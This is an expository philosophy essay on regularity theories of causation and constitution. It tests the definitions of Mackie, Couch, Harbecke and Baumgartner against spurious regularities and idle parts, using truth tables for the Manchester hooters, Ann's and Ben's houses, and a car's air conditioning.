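# Spurious regularities and inert parts as counterexamples to regularity theories of constitution

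## Regularity theories of causes and of the working parts of mechanisms

A regularity theory of constitution is an account of what makes something a working part of a mechanism. Roughly, a part belongs to the mechanism behind a system's behaviour if the part's activity is a member of some combination that regularly occurs with that behaviour and has no superfluous members. Jens Harbecke and Mark Couch put forward the first theories of this type in 2010 and 2011. Both drew on the regularity theory of causation, whose best-known version comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) summarises Hume's theory in three conditions: the cause comes before the effect, the two are close together in space and time, and every event of the cause's type is followed by an event of the effect's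 type. The theory's main attraction has always been that it doesn't need hidden powers or necessary connections in nature.

Regularity theories of causation also have the well-known difficulty that two effects of one cause regularly occur together, although neither causes the other. When factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, workers in London go home, but the Manchester hooters do not cause them to leave. The same problem threatens regularity theories of constitution. A part of a system may regularly accompany the system's behaviour without contributing to it, and a theory based only on regularities may then count it as a working part.

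### Sufficient and necessary conditions

In *Regularity Theories Reassessed* (2008), Baumgartner uses a match to explain the logic. Suppose a match always lights when somebody strikes it properly, its head is dry and oxygen is present. Each of these conditions is a factor, a type of event or state that can be present or absent. Together they are sufficient for the lighting, which means only that whenever all of them are present, the match lights.

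A sufficient combination of factors can include some that are not causes. If striking a match, dryness and oxygen are together sufficient for the match to light, then so are those three factors and somebody's singing a song, because adding a factor to a sufficient combination leaves it sufficient. In 1930 the philosopher C. D. Broad proposed counting only combinations without redundant members. Such a combination is minimally sufficient, which means that it is sufficient but would not be if any one of its factors were removed.

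The table below lists some configurations, that is, combinations of presence (1) and absence (0), for a world where striking is the only way to light a match.

| Striking | Dry head | Oxygen | Song | Match lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The top two rows differ only in the song, and the match lights in both. In each of the other rows, one of the remaining factors is missing and the match stays unlit, even when there is singing. Striking, dryness and oxygen therefore form a minimally sufficient condition, and the song is redundant. These results depend on the factor frame, the set of factors included in the analysis. Baumgartner warns that adding the right factor to a small frame can make a seemingly indispensable condition redundant.

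A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it. In the world of the table, striking is necessary. In the real world it is not, since one can also hold the match in a flame. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the flame also requires a dry head and oxygen, and that there is no further way of lighting a match. Then neither combination is necessary, but their disjunction (the statement that at least one of them is present) is:

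(striking ∧ dryness ∧ oxygen) ∨ (flame ∧ dryness ∧ oxygen) ↔ lighting

The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" (allowing both), and ↔ means "if and only if". Dryness and oxygen occur in both disjuncts, so each is necessary.

Necessary conditions can include redundant parts, just as sufficient ones can. If every lighting of a match involves a strike or a flame, then every lighting also involves a strike, a flame or a church bell. A second requirement therefore excludes redundant disjuncts. A disjunction of sufficient conditions is minimally necessary if at least one disjunct is present whenever the outcome is, and if removing any one disjunct would make this false. The strike and the flame are both needed, since some matches light by the strike alone and others by the flame alone. A minimally necessary disjunction of minimally sufficient conditions is called a "minimal theory" of the outcome.

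Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May proposed the requirement of minimal necessity in 2001 to deal with spurious regularities, which are true regularities, like that of the hooters, that hold only because both sides depend on something else. The requirement also excludes contradictory conditions. The presence of oxygen together with its absence is logically sufficient for any outcome, because the combination never occurs and so never occurs without the outcome. But no disjunction needs such a disjunct to cover a case, so minimal necessity excludes it.

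### Mackie and the house fire

The regularity theories of constitution descend from J. L. Mackie's regularity theory of causation. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) imagines a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short-circuit. The experts cannot mean that the short-circuit was necessary for the fire, since an overturned oil stove would have done as well. Nor can they mean that it was sufficient, since there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot.

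According to Mackie, to say that a short-circuit caused a fire is to say that it belonged to a set of conditions, including the presence of inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler, that was sufficient for the fire but would not have been sufficient without the short-circuit. Other sets could have started a fire too. The short-circuit was thus "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", and the initials of the four adjectives give the term INUS condition. Mackie immediately weakens "necessary" to "nonredundant", meaning only that the short-circuit was not superfluous, because something else might have combined with the same inflammable material to start the fire.

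On Mackie's formal definition, A is an INUS condition of an outcome P if there are some X and some Y such that "A and X, or else Y" is both necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X alone is sufficient. In the example, A is the short-circuit, X is the rest of its minimally sufficient set, and Y is the disjunction of all other minimally sufficient conditions of the fire. Mackie calls A "at least" an INUS condition to include simpler cases, in which A is sufficient without X or there is no alternative Y. The claim that the short-circuit caused this particular fire also requires that A and X were present on that occasion and that every alternative without A was absent.

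Mackie requires the complete disjunction to be necessary for the outcome, but not minimally necessary. It includes every minimally sufficient condition, even one it could lose and still be necessary, and so it includes the Manchester hooters.

### Mechanisms, constituents and mere parts

Biologists, neuroscientists and psychologists often explain the behaviour of a whole system by describing what goes on inside it, rather than by naming an earlier cause. The behaviour is the phenomenon, and the mechanism is the organised parts and activities that together make it up. Couch's *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* (2011) uses the example of the eye's capacity to discriminate colours. Light passes through the pupil and reaches the receptors in the retina, where molecules of rhodopsin react to it. This reaction leads to a signal that travels along the optic nerve.

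The eye also contains waste products, which drift through its interior and do nothing for colour discrimination. Philosophers therefore distinguish constituents (also called "components" or "constitutively relevant parts"), whose activity belongs to the mechanism for the phenomenon, from mere parts, which lie inside the system but do not belong to the mechanism. The distinction is always relative to a phenomenon. Couch points out that the lens system adjusts the light in the eye but that merely acquiring information from light does not depend on it, so the lens can be a constituent for one capacity of the eye and a mere part for another.

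Without some such distinction, the idea of a mechanistic explanation would have little content. An inventory of everything inside the eyeball would include rhodopsin but would not show what colour discrimination depends on. Carl Craver, whose book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) set off most of this debate, held that a good explanation in neuroscience describes all the relevant components and nothing else. Couch adds that the distinction also matters to older debates about reduction. Philosophers have long argued over whether different mechanisms can realize the same capacity, and one cannot tell whether two mechanisms differ without knowing which parts belong to them. If waste products belonged to the mechanism, two people's eyes would discriminate colours by different mechanisms merely because they contained different debris.

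Regularity theories arose as an alternative to mutual manipulability, Craver's own proposal for distinguishing constituents from other parts of a system. Under his proposal, a part is a constituent if one can change the phenomenon by intervening on the part and change the part by intervening on the phenomenon. Couch illustrates the test with the pupil. Researchers could give drops that keep the pupil from adjusting and see whether brightness discrimination changes, then block the incoming light and see whether the pupil responds. Craver requires the interventions to be ideal, meaning that intervening on the part may affect the phenomenon only through the part, and vice versa. Couch objects that researchers can use the test to find out whether a part is relevant, but that it does not explain what relevance is. In *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), Baumgartner and Casini raise the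 more serious objection that such ideal interventions do not exist. A phenomenon cannot change without some change in its constituents, so anything that acts on the phenomenon also acts on some constituent by a separate route. Craver and two colleagues replaced the test in 2021 with one based on matched experiments. Baumgartner and Casini reply in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025) that the new test can identify constituents but can never show that a part is not one.

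### Couch's definition

Couch carries Mackie's idea over from causes to parts almost word for word. Couch defines a relevant part as an "insufficient but nonredundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient mechanism" that realizes a capacity (others speak of phenomena). Suppose a structure with the parts A, B, C and D realizes a capacity F, which requires only A, B and C. Each of these three is then an INUS component, and the mechanism for F consists of A, B and C in their particular organisation. D is an irrelevant part that the explanation should leave out.

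Only part of Mackie's account carries over from causes to mechanisms. A short-circuit and the fire it causes are separate events, one after the other, but a mechanism and its capacity are present at the same time. Couch also takes the mechanism to guarantee the capacity more strictly than any cause guarantees its effect. "Sufficient" therefore no longer expresses a causal relation, while "unnecessary" still allows for other mechanisms with the same capacity.

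Spare parts are also a problem for Couch's definition. A person has two kidneys, and if one fails the other can take over its work, so neither seems necessary for filtering the blood. Couch answers that the definition concerns a particular occasion, and that the kidney that did the filtering was necessary for the filtering that took place then, whatever the other kidney might have done. This gives the right verdict, but one must already know which kidney played a role on that occasion, and a definition of relevance should presumably supply that knowledge. A theory based on which types of event occur together across many occasions does not depend on the single occasion in this way.

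### Harbecke's definition

Harbecke's theory does start from types. It first appeared in *Mechanistic Constitution in Neurobiological Explanations* (2010), and Harbecke (2014), in *Regularity Constitution and the Location of Mechanistic Levels*, restates it with slightly different clauses. Let φ be a type of activity that goes on in a part, and ψ the type of phenomenon. Then φ constitutes ψ if and only if:

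1. φ belongs to a minimally sufficient condition of ψ, consisting of φ and perhaps some further factors X;
2. this condition is one disjunct in a disjunction of minimally sufficient conditions of ψ, and the disjunction is minimally necessary for ψ;
3. whenever φ and X occur together, their occurrences are part of an occurrence of ψ, and that occurrence of ψ is in turn part of theirs taken together.

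In the 2010 version, the two halves of the last clause were separate conditions, which is why the definition appears with either three or four clauses.

Harbecke's main example comes from research on memory. Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in the strength of the connections between nerve cells. In one region of the hippocampus, a brain structure, it involves the activation of NMDA receptors. Activating the receptors is not enough, so X stands for whatever else has to happen in the cells. Experimenters have also found potentiation elsewhere in the hippocampus that does not depend on these receptors, so the minimal theory of potentiation needs a further disjunct. Harbecke counts it as a strength of the definition that it can express such incomplete knowledge, since researchers may know that φ belongs to some minimally sufficient condition well before they can fill in X or list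 the alternatives.

Baumgartner's definitions of causation require the instances of cause and effect to be distinct and close together, whereas Harbecke's parthood clause for constitution requires the instances of mechanism and phenomenon to coincide. Each must be part of the other, and in the theory of parts and wholes that Harbecke adopts, things that are parts of each other are identical. The mechanism in action and the phenomenon therefore occupy the same region of space and time. Harbecke remarks that it would be odd if the neural mechanisms of a rat's learning were all in the rat and some of the learning took place outside it. The clause also yields a criterion of reduction. If the minimal theory has a single disjunct, the conjunction in it and the phenomenon always occur together and in the same place, and Harbecke concludes that they are the same type. If there are several disjuncts,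 the phenomenon is not identical with any of them.

Requiring constituents to be parts of the system excludes things outside it, such as a thermometer on the laboratory wall that happens to track what the rat is doing, but it does little to exclude inert parts. An inert part is inside the system by definition, and its activity can fall within the space and time of the phenomenon as easily as a constituent's can. The clauses on sufficiency and necessity therefore have to distinguish inert parts from constituents.

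Couch's and Harbecke's theories differ here, although the literature usually mentions them together. Couch's requirement of a nonredundant part of a sufficient mechanism corresponds to Harbecke's first clause, but Couch has no equivalent of the second. The word "unnecessary" in Couch's definition permits alternative mechanisms, but it does not require that the alternatives together cover every occurrence of the capacity, or that each be needed to do so. Reading Mackie's full definition into Couch's use of Mackie's term would make the disjunction of mechanisms necessary, but not minimally necessary, because Mackie never required that. Couch also disclaims commitment to the rest of Mackie's theory. Since Couch promises conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for relevance, any mere part that satisfies the definition is a counterexample to it.

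### Three kinds of idle part

Mere parts do not all threaten the definitions in the same way, as the example of a moving car shows. In Baumgartner and Casini's *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, the constituents of a car's cruising along a road include the running engine, the transmission of momentum to the axle and the turning wheels, but not the ashtray or the air conditioning.

The ashtray is an inert part. It contributes nothing to the car's motion, and nothing that contributes to the motion acts on the ashtray. It is like the song in the match example, because any combination that includes the ashtray and is sufficient for the cruise is still sufficient when the ashtray is removed.

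The air conditioning is harder to dismiss because the engine drives it. Craver calls such a part a "sterile effect", meaning that a constituent acts on it but it does not act on the phenomenon. (Craver's best-known example of a mere correlate is the change in blood flow that accompanies mental tasks.) If only the engine can power the air conditioning, cold air from the vents guarantees that the engine is running, so cold air can replace the running engine in a sufficient condition. But the driver can switch the air conditioning off and keep driving, so in some configurations the engine runs and the air conditioning does not. Whether a definition can use these configurations to rule out the air conditioning as a constituent depends on whether it requires minimal necessity.

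Now suppose that the manufacturer leaves out the switch, so that the air conditioning runs exactly when the engine does. The air conditioning still contributes nothing to the cruise. But its running and the engine's running are now coextensive, so no row of any table has a 1 for one of them and a 0 for the other. If the air conditioning replaces the engine in any true formula of the kind that regularity theories use, the resulting formula is also true and no less economical. A mechanic could cut the belt between the two, and the car would drive on, which would add a new row to the table. Until somebody does this or the belt breaks, the regularities give no reason to prefer the engine.

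## Factory hooters in Manchester and workers leaving in London

Mackie later recognised, in *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), that his theory counts the Manchester hooters as a cause of the London workers' leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the example to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). The Londoners always leave a moment after the hooters sound, but nobody in London is listening to the hooters. Both events happen because it is five o'clock. Two factories across the road from each other, each with its own clock, would raise the same problem, so the distance between the cities is not essential.

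Exceptions to the regularity do not save the theory, because Mackie builds them into the condition. Somebody may test the hooters at eleven in the morning, and then they sound while London stays at work. Mackie's condition therefore combines the sounding of the hooters with the absence of anything that would make them sound at another time. It also includes whatever else is needed, besides its being five o'clock, for the Londoners to stop work, such as automatic devices that set off London's own hooters. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, Mackie writes that this combination is "unconditionally followed by the Londoners stopping work". The Manchester hooters are a non-redundant member of it, just as the short-circuit is a non-redundant member of the conditions for the house fire.

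Mackie concluded that the regularity theory is at best incomplete and lacks an account of causal priority. As a first approximation, a cause is prior to its effect if an agent could in principle have prevented the effect by preventing the cause. Silencing London's own hooters would keep workers there from leaving, but silencing Manchester's would not. Mackie did not want causation to depend on agents, so his final definition relies on when events become fixed, or settled. Roughly, a cause is prior to its effect if at some time the cause was fixed and the effect was still open. The Manchester hooters and the London departure become fixed together, and no causal chain runs from five o'clock through those hooters to the departure, so the hooters are not prior.

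This definition fails if determinism is true, because every event is then fixed from the start. According to lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, Mackie admitted this but was not worried, since nobody knows that strict determinism holds. The failure is a bigger problem for regularity theories than Mackie allowed. On these theories, causes guarantee their effects, and the more widely this holds, the fewer open events there are for the definition to use.

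The same notes show that the problem also affects Mackie's analysis of our ordinary idea of a cause as an event without which the effect would not have occurred. On a normal afternoon, it seems true that if the hooters had not sounded, it would not have been five o'clock, and the Londoners would not have left. Mackie had to add causal priority to this analysis too. Still, regularity theories suffered most from side effects of this kind. David Lewis criticised them in 1973 and proposed a theory based on counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened otherwise), and for decades most philosophers working on causation followed Lewis.

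### The case as a truth table

Five factors are enough to check the case row by row:

- C: it is five o'clock on a working day.
- D: somebody tests the Manchester hooters.
- E: a power cut stops work in London.
- A: the Manchester hooters sound.
- B: the London workers leave.

Suppose that five o'clock is enough by itself to set off the hooters and to send the workers home. A test also sets off the hooters, a power cut also sends the workers home, and nothing else does either. So A is present exactly when C or D is, and B exactly when C or E is. Baumgartner uses the same structure, with the same letters, to discuss spurious regularities in general. If the three causes can occur in any combination, there are eight configurations. (The sign ¬ means "not", so the last column shows when the hooters sound without a test.)

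| Row | C: five o'clock | D: test | E: power cut | A: hooters | B: workers leave | A ∧ ¬D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hooters sound without a test in rows 3 and 4, and the workers leave in both, so A ∧ ¬D is sufficient for B. If the hooters are sounding and nobody is testing them, it must be five o'clock, when the workers leave. Neither factor is sufficient alone. In row 6 a test sets off the hooters at another hour and the workers stay at work, and in row 8 there is no test but the workers also stay. A ∧ ¬D is therefore minimally sufficient for B.

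The following formula is true in all eight rows:

(A ∧ ¬D) ∨ C ∨ E ↔ B

This regularity has the form that Mackie's definition requires, "A and X, or else Y", where A is the sounding of the Manchester hooters, X is the absence of a test, and Y is "five o'clock or a power cut". The sounding of the hooters is therefore an INUS condition of the London workers' leaving. The absence of a test is one too, so the definition implies that it is part of the reason the workers leave.

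Mackie's extra requirement for particular occasions, that every alternative without the factor was absent, rules out the real cause along with the spurious one. The hooters fail it because whenever they sound without a test, it is also five o'clock. On an ordinary afternoon, five o'clock fails it too, because the hooters are then sounding without a test, which is an alternative that does not include five o'clock.

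Mackie's theory counts the Manchester hooters as a cause of the London workers leaving because its necessary condition may contain redundant alternatives. In *A Regularity Theoretic Approach to Actual Causation* (2013), Baumgartner finds the same fault in Richard Wright's NESS test, which is influential in legal theory. The test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

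### Removing the redundant alternative

Graßhoff and May's requirement of minimal necessity removes such alternatives. The next table applies this requirement to the hooters and lists, for each disjunction, the rows in which the workers leave although no disjunct is present. A disjunction is necessary for the workers' leaving only if there are no such rows.

| Disjunction | Departures it does not cover |
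|---|---|
| (A ∧ ¬D) ∨ C ∨ E | none |
| C ∨ E | none |
| (A ∧ ¬D) ∨ C | rows 5 and 7 |
| (A ∧ ¬D) ∨ E | row 2 |
| A ∧ ¬D | rows 1, 2, 5 and 7 |
| C | rows 5 and 7 |
| E | rows 2 and 4 |

The disjunction of all three members is necessary, and it remains necessary when A ∧ ¬D is removed. Neither C nor E can then be removed, because neither is necessary on its own. The only minimal theory of the workers' leaving is therefore "five o'clock or a power cut", which does not include the hooters.

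A ∧ ¬D is redundant because it implies C, while C does not imply it. The hooters sound without a test only at five o'clock, so five o'clock already covers every departure that A ∧ ¬D covers. May showed in 1999 that each disjunct of a minimally necessary condition must accompany the outcome at least once while all the others are absent. Five o'clock does so whenever there is no power cut, and a power cut does so at any other hour. A ∧ ¬D can never do so when five o'clock is one of the other disjuncts.

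However, real causes can also imply C. Suppose C is a time signal sent to both cities, rather than five o'clock, and either of two clocks, F and G, can trigger it. Each clock's striking implies the signal, so both clocks are redundant in the disjunction F ∨ G ∨ C ∨ E, even though they cause the workers to leave by triggering the signal. In the 2008 article, Baumgartner allows for such indirect causes through chains in which each member belongs to a minimal theory of the next. The 2013 article points out that an outcome can also have several minimal theories. If the signal is left out, F ∨ G ∨ E is a minimal theory of the workers' leaving that includes both clocks. No minimal theory of their leaving includes the hooters, provided that the causes occur in all combinations. A factor therefore needs to belong to only one minimal theory of an outcome to count as a cause of it.

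The requirement also rules out many coincidences. Baumgartner imagines that Harold Bride, the junior wireless operator on the Titanic, lit a Havana cigar for the only time in his life just before the ship struck the iceberg. Whenever Bride lights a Havana, then, a ship sinks. But the cigar is accompanied by a collision with an iceberg, and most such collisions occur without the cigar, so the cigar is redundant among the causes of shipwrecks. This reasoning works only if the outcome is a shipwreck in general. If the outcome is the sinking of the Titanic, the cigar, the collision and the sinking each occur exactly once, together, and Baumgartner concedes that one cannot tell from the regularities which is the cause. The remedy is to describe the events more broadly, so that there are more cases to compare.

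### A test of the hooters at five o'clock

The exclusion of the hooters depends entirely on row 2, which describes a day when somebody tests the hooters at five o'clock and there is no power cut in London. (A ∧ ¬D) ∨ E covers every other departure. Suppose that no such day ever occurs, perhaps because the factories only test their hooters in the morning. Then this formula is true without exception:

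(A ∧ ¬D) ∨ E ↔ B

It is also free of redundancy, since it needs its first disjunct to cover the ordinary afternoons of row 4 and its second to cover the power cuts of row 7. The workers' leaving now has two minimal theories, "five o'clock or a power cut" and "hooters without a test, or a power cut". A factor needs to belong to only one of them to count as a cause, so the hooters count as a cause again.

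If tests take place only in the morning, row 1 disappears too, and five o'clock (C) and A ∧ ¬D become coextensive. But the hooters return to the formula even if row 1 remains. When a test and a power cut both fall at five o'clock, C is present and A ∧ ¬D is not. This difference does not affect the formula, because the power cut accounts for the workers' departure.

A rival story shows why row 2 matters. Suppose the London workers listen to the Manchester hooters over a telephone line and go home when they hear them, unless they know that somebody is running a test. Five o'clock now causes the hooters to sound, and the hooters cause the workers to leave. This story gives the same results as the original in seven of the eight rows. The exception is row 2, where there is a test at five o'clock and no power cut. The workers in the original story leave because it is five o'clock, while those on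 the telephone line stay because they attribute the sound to the test. If nobody ever runs a test at five o'clock, a common cause and a causal chain produce the same table, and a theory that uses only the table cannot distinguish them.

Baumgartner requires only that the decisive configuration exist in a "tenseless sense", so it may lie in the distant past or in the future, and no researcher needs to have seen it. A single test at five o'clock, past or future, would exclude the hooters as a cause. This makes the theory less dependent on what evidence anyone has, but it has the strange consequence that whether the hooters are a cause of the workers' leaving today may depend on whether somebody in Manchester runs a test at five o'clock next century.

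Baumgartner accepts that, on a regularity theory, whether one event causes another depends on other events of the same types, not just on what happens between the two. Many philosophers find this implausible because they think causation depends only on the particular sequence of events. Baumgartner declines to argue about this intuition and adds that counterfactual theories also conflict with it.

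In *Minimal Theory of Causation and Causal Distinctions*, Sikorski (2021) also objects to letting a single case settle whether one thing causes another, though for a different reason. If one person tends to get a rash from grass pollen, the theory makes it true that contact with grass pollen causes rashes. Sikorski thinks we mean something stronger by such a general claim. This objection concerns how easily the theory counts something as a cause, but the hooters show that a single case can also be enough to rule something out as a cause.

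### When nobody has recorded the time

Even if every configuration occurs, researchers can recognise an alternative as redundant only if they have found the cause that makes it so. Suppose that a group of researchers records the hooters, the tests, the power cuts and the departures, but not the time of day. Rows 2 and 6 then look identical to them. In both, the hooters sound, a test is going on and there is no power cut, but the workers leave in row 2 and stay in row 6. No combination of the recorded factors can account for that. The researchers infer that there is some cause they have missed and write Y for it:

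(A ∧ ¬D) ∨ E ∨ Y ↔ B

As far as they can tell, this is a minimal theory that includes the hooters. Once they take the clock into account, C replaces Y and A ∧ ¬D becomes redundant. The hooters seemed to make a difference only because the factor frame was too small.

Baumgartner therefore adds a second condition, permanence. Under the 2013 definition, a factor is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a minimal theory of the outcome in some factor frame and still belongs to one in every suitable enlargement of that frame. The hooters fail this condition because they drop out of the minimal theory once the time of day is added to the frame, while five o'clock stays in. A suitable enlargement adds no artificial factors and no factors that are logically connected with those already in the frame or related to them as part to whole. The part-whole restriction needs revision when the theory is applied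 to parts and wholes.

Permanence does not help, however, if nobody ever tests the hooters at five o'clock. Researchers who ignore the time then find that (A ∧ ¬D) ∨ E accounts for every departure, so they do not need a Y and have no hint that they have missed anything. If they later add the time of day to their frame, they find a second minimal theory, but the one with the hooters remains true and free of redundancy. A new column in the table cannot make a formula redundant, because redundancy depends only on the formula's own factors and the outcome.

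New rows in the table can reveal cases that the formula with the hooters does not cover. Baumgartner follows Mackie in relating every regularity to a background of constant conditions, and a larger frame may let one of these conditions vary. Suppose the hooters run on steam and the researchers have so far considered only days with a full boiler. If they include days without steam, they will see the London workers leave at five o'clock although the Manchester hooters are silent.

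May also found a warning sign that researchers can look for before they discover the common cause. According to Baumgartner, spurious conditions like A ∧ ¬D contain factors that cannot both be absent. Here the factors are the sounding of the hooters (A) and the absence of a test (¬D). Both would be absent only if somebody tested the hooters and they stayed silent, which no row of the table shows, because a test always sets them off. By contrast, two conditions for lighting a match, that it is struck and that it is dry, can both be absent.

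The sign is only grounds for suspicion. In the story of the telephone line, a test also sets off the hooters every time, so the two members of the condition, the hooters sounding and there being no test, again cannot both be absent. Yet the hooters sounding without a test does cause those workers to go home. The sign shows that one member of a condition depends causally on the other, which can also be true of a real cause.

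### What the repairs assume

Both repairs presuppose determinism. The argument that A ∧ ¬D guarantees B requires that the hooters never sound without a cause and that five o'clock always sends the workers home. If a few Londoners stay late at random, five o'clock is no longer sufficient for everyone's departure, so the theory cannot be used to identify it as a cause, let alone to distinguish it from the hooters. Sikorski objects that the theory also yields no verdict where a deterministic mechanism may exist but nobody knows it, as with smoking and lung cancer.

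Part of this objection has an answer, since a minimal theory can leave the unknown members of a condition unspecified, as Harbecke's does for memory. But part of it still stands, because researchers who have only statistics cannot infer such a condition from their data.

Baumgartner (2007), in *Complex Causal Structures*, defends determinism against the objection that some quantum processes, such as radioactive decay, seem to be irreducibly random. Baumgartner argues that it is an open question whether these processes are causal, and that probabilistic theories of causation cannot account for them either, since the processes violate those theories' central assumptions. This may be a fair reply about physics, but it does not address cases like smoking.

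The repairs also work only if each effect has at least two alternative causes. Without tests and power cuts, the table would shrink to two rows, one in which it is five o'clock, the hooters sound and the workers leave, and one in which none of this happens. Any of the three factors could then replace any other in a true formula. Baumgartner describes a universe of this kind, with one common cause, two effects and nothing else, and admits that the regularity between the effects would be spurious, free of redundancy and permanent. Baumgartner thinks such worlds do not count against a theory of causation in the actual world, where causes are plentiful, and suspects that a world so simple has no determinate causal relations.

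Andreas and Günther (2024), in *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, agree that the assumption seems true of the actual world but point out that it is contingent. They want a theory that also gives the right answer in a world where one event is the only cause of another. If a theory that relies on the assumption is meant to say what causation is, a possible world in which it misidentifies a cause is a counterexample, but a theory meant to guide research only has to be right about the actual world.

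Research has a nearer difficulty, though, because two alternative causes for each effect are not enough to exclude the hooters. In the version with morning tests, the hooters and the workers' leaving have two causes each, and the hooters still return, because a test never coincides with five o'clock. The alternative causes have to occur in the right combinations as well as exist. (They must also not all be common to both effects, since two effects that share every cause are coextensive. Some philosophers try to separate such effects by the direction in which one can infer one event from another.)

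The permanence requirement makes every conclusion that a factor is a cause provisional. One enlargement of the frame that makes the factor redundant overturns the conclusion, but no number of enlargements that leave the factor in place can prove it, because there may always be another factor to consider. Baumgartner concedes that permanence may be hard to establish and replies that such uncertainty is typical of all causal discovery. But his theory makes permanence part of the definition of a cause, so researchers who have not considered every suitable frame cannot be certain that even five o'clock is a cause of the workers' leaving.

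## Side effects that share every cause with the outcome

The hooters are not part of the minimal theory because a test can set them off without anyone going home. Some side effects, however, have only causes that also bring about the outcome, so the requirement of minimal necessity does not exclude them.

In *Complex Causal Structures*, Baumgartner imagines a city with exactly two power stations and two houses. Either station can supply both houses, and one house also has a generator. Let the house without a generator belong to Ann and the other to Ben. The case has five factors:

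- C: the first power station is running.
- D: the second power station is running.
- E: Ben's generator is running.
- A: Ann's house has power.
- B: Ben's house has power.

Each house has its own line from the grid, so Ann's power supply doesn't affect Ben's. Ann has power exactly when C or D is present, and Ben has power exactly when C, D or E is present.

| Row | C: station 1 | D: station 2 | E: Ben's generator | A: Ann has power | B: Ben has power |
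|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real causes of Ben's power form a minimal theory, C ∨ D ∨ E ↔ B. Rows 4, 6 and 7 show that it needs all three disjuncts. But another formula is also true in every row:

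A ∨ E ↔ B

If Ann's lights are on, a station must be running, so Ben has power too. The formula needs A for row 4 and E for row 7, so it contains nothing redundant. It is a second minimal theory of Ben's power, and it includes Ann's power.

Five o'clock made the hooters redundant because it covered departures that they didn't. Ann's power covers every case that the two stations cover, so it can replace both, which also shortens the formula. The usual assumption that each effect has at least two alternative causes doesn't rule this out, since Ann's power has two and Ben's has three. Sikorski, who criticises the minimal theory on other grounds, credits it with escaping the traditional counterexamples to Mackie. It does escape the hooters example, but it doesn't escape the example of Ann's house.

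Suppose an electrician had run Ben's grid supply through Ann's fuse box. Power in her house would then be a real cause of power in his, as a link in a chain from the stations to Ben, but the table would stay the same. Baumgartner's example of such a chain is a car whose engine starts if somebody turns the key or short-circuits the ignition cable, and which moves if the engine runs or somebody pushes it. If turning the key is C, short-circuiting the cable is D, pushing the car is E, the running engine is A and the car's motion is B, the car produces the same eight rows as the houses, although the engine clearly does move the car.

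### Entangled effects and the chain problem

Baumgartner calls two factors "entangled" if every factor in the minimally sufficient conditions of one also belongs to a minimally sufficient condition of the other. An "entangled epiphenomenon" is a structure in which two entangled factors share common causes and neither acts on the other, as with the two houses.

Every causal chain has a double of this kind, which one constructs by removing the arrow from the middle link to the outcome and drawing new arrows to the outcome from each cause of the middle link. Baumgartner proves that the new structure allows exactly the same configurations as the chain, and calls this the chain problem. But if each of two effects has a cause that the other lacks, as the hooters and the London departures do, no chain fits the table. Configurations can therefore rule out a chain, but they can never establish one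 by themselves. Probabilistic theories have a similar difficulty, because a chain of three factors and a common cause with two effects can produce the same statistical dependencies.

Baumgartner's remedy is to add factors. If Ann buys a generator, she can have power when Ben has none, so her power no longer guarantees his. Adding factors does not separate the engine from the car's motion. Jumper cables can also start the engine, but in the simplified example anything that starts the engine also moves the car. This must hold in any chain, because whatever is sufficient for the middle link can replace it in a sufficient condition of the outcome. Baumgartner therefore proposes that entangled factors belong to a chain if and only if they stay entangled however many factors one adds.

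Ann's house is like the hooters, and her generator plays the role of the test. The timing matters here too, because her power drops out of the minimal theories of Ben's power only if she runs her generator at least once while a station is working and Ben's generator is off. People usually buy generators for blackouts, so this condition may not be met.

A blown fuse in Ann's house would also help. Only her house goes dark if the two houses have separate lines, but both go dark if Ben's supply runs through her fuse box. One blown fuse may not be enough, though. If the fuse blows only while the first station is running, A ∨ C ∨ E is still a minimal theory of Ben's power, because A is needed to cover the days when only the second station runs.

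In practice, houses have enough fuses, batteries and faulty cables that the right combinations probably occur somewhere. But Baumgartner admits that there might be "anomalous" side effects that no further factor separates from the outcome. The regularities would then favor neither the common cause nor the chain. Baumgartner prefers the chain because it explains why the two factors stay entangled, while a common cause only allows them to. The chain is also simpler, since it needs four arrows in the example and the common cause needs five.

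These are sensible reasons for a researcher to guess that a structure is a chain, although counting arrows favours the wrong answer for Ann and Ben. But Baumgartner also writes the preference for chains into the definition of a minimal theory, so it determines what counts as a chain instead of helping to estimate which structure is there. An anomalous side effect would then be a cause by definition, and nobody who called it a cause could be mistaken.

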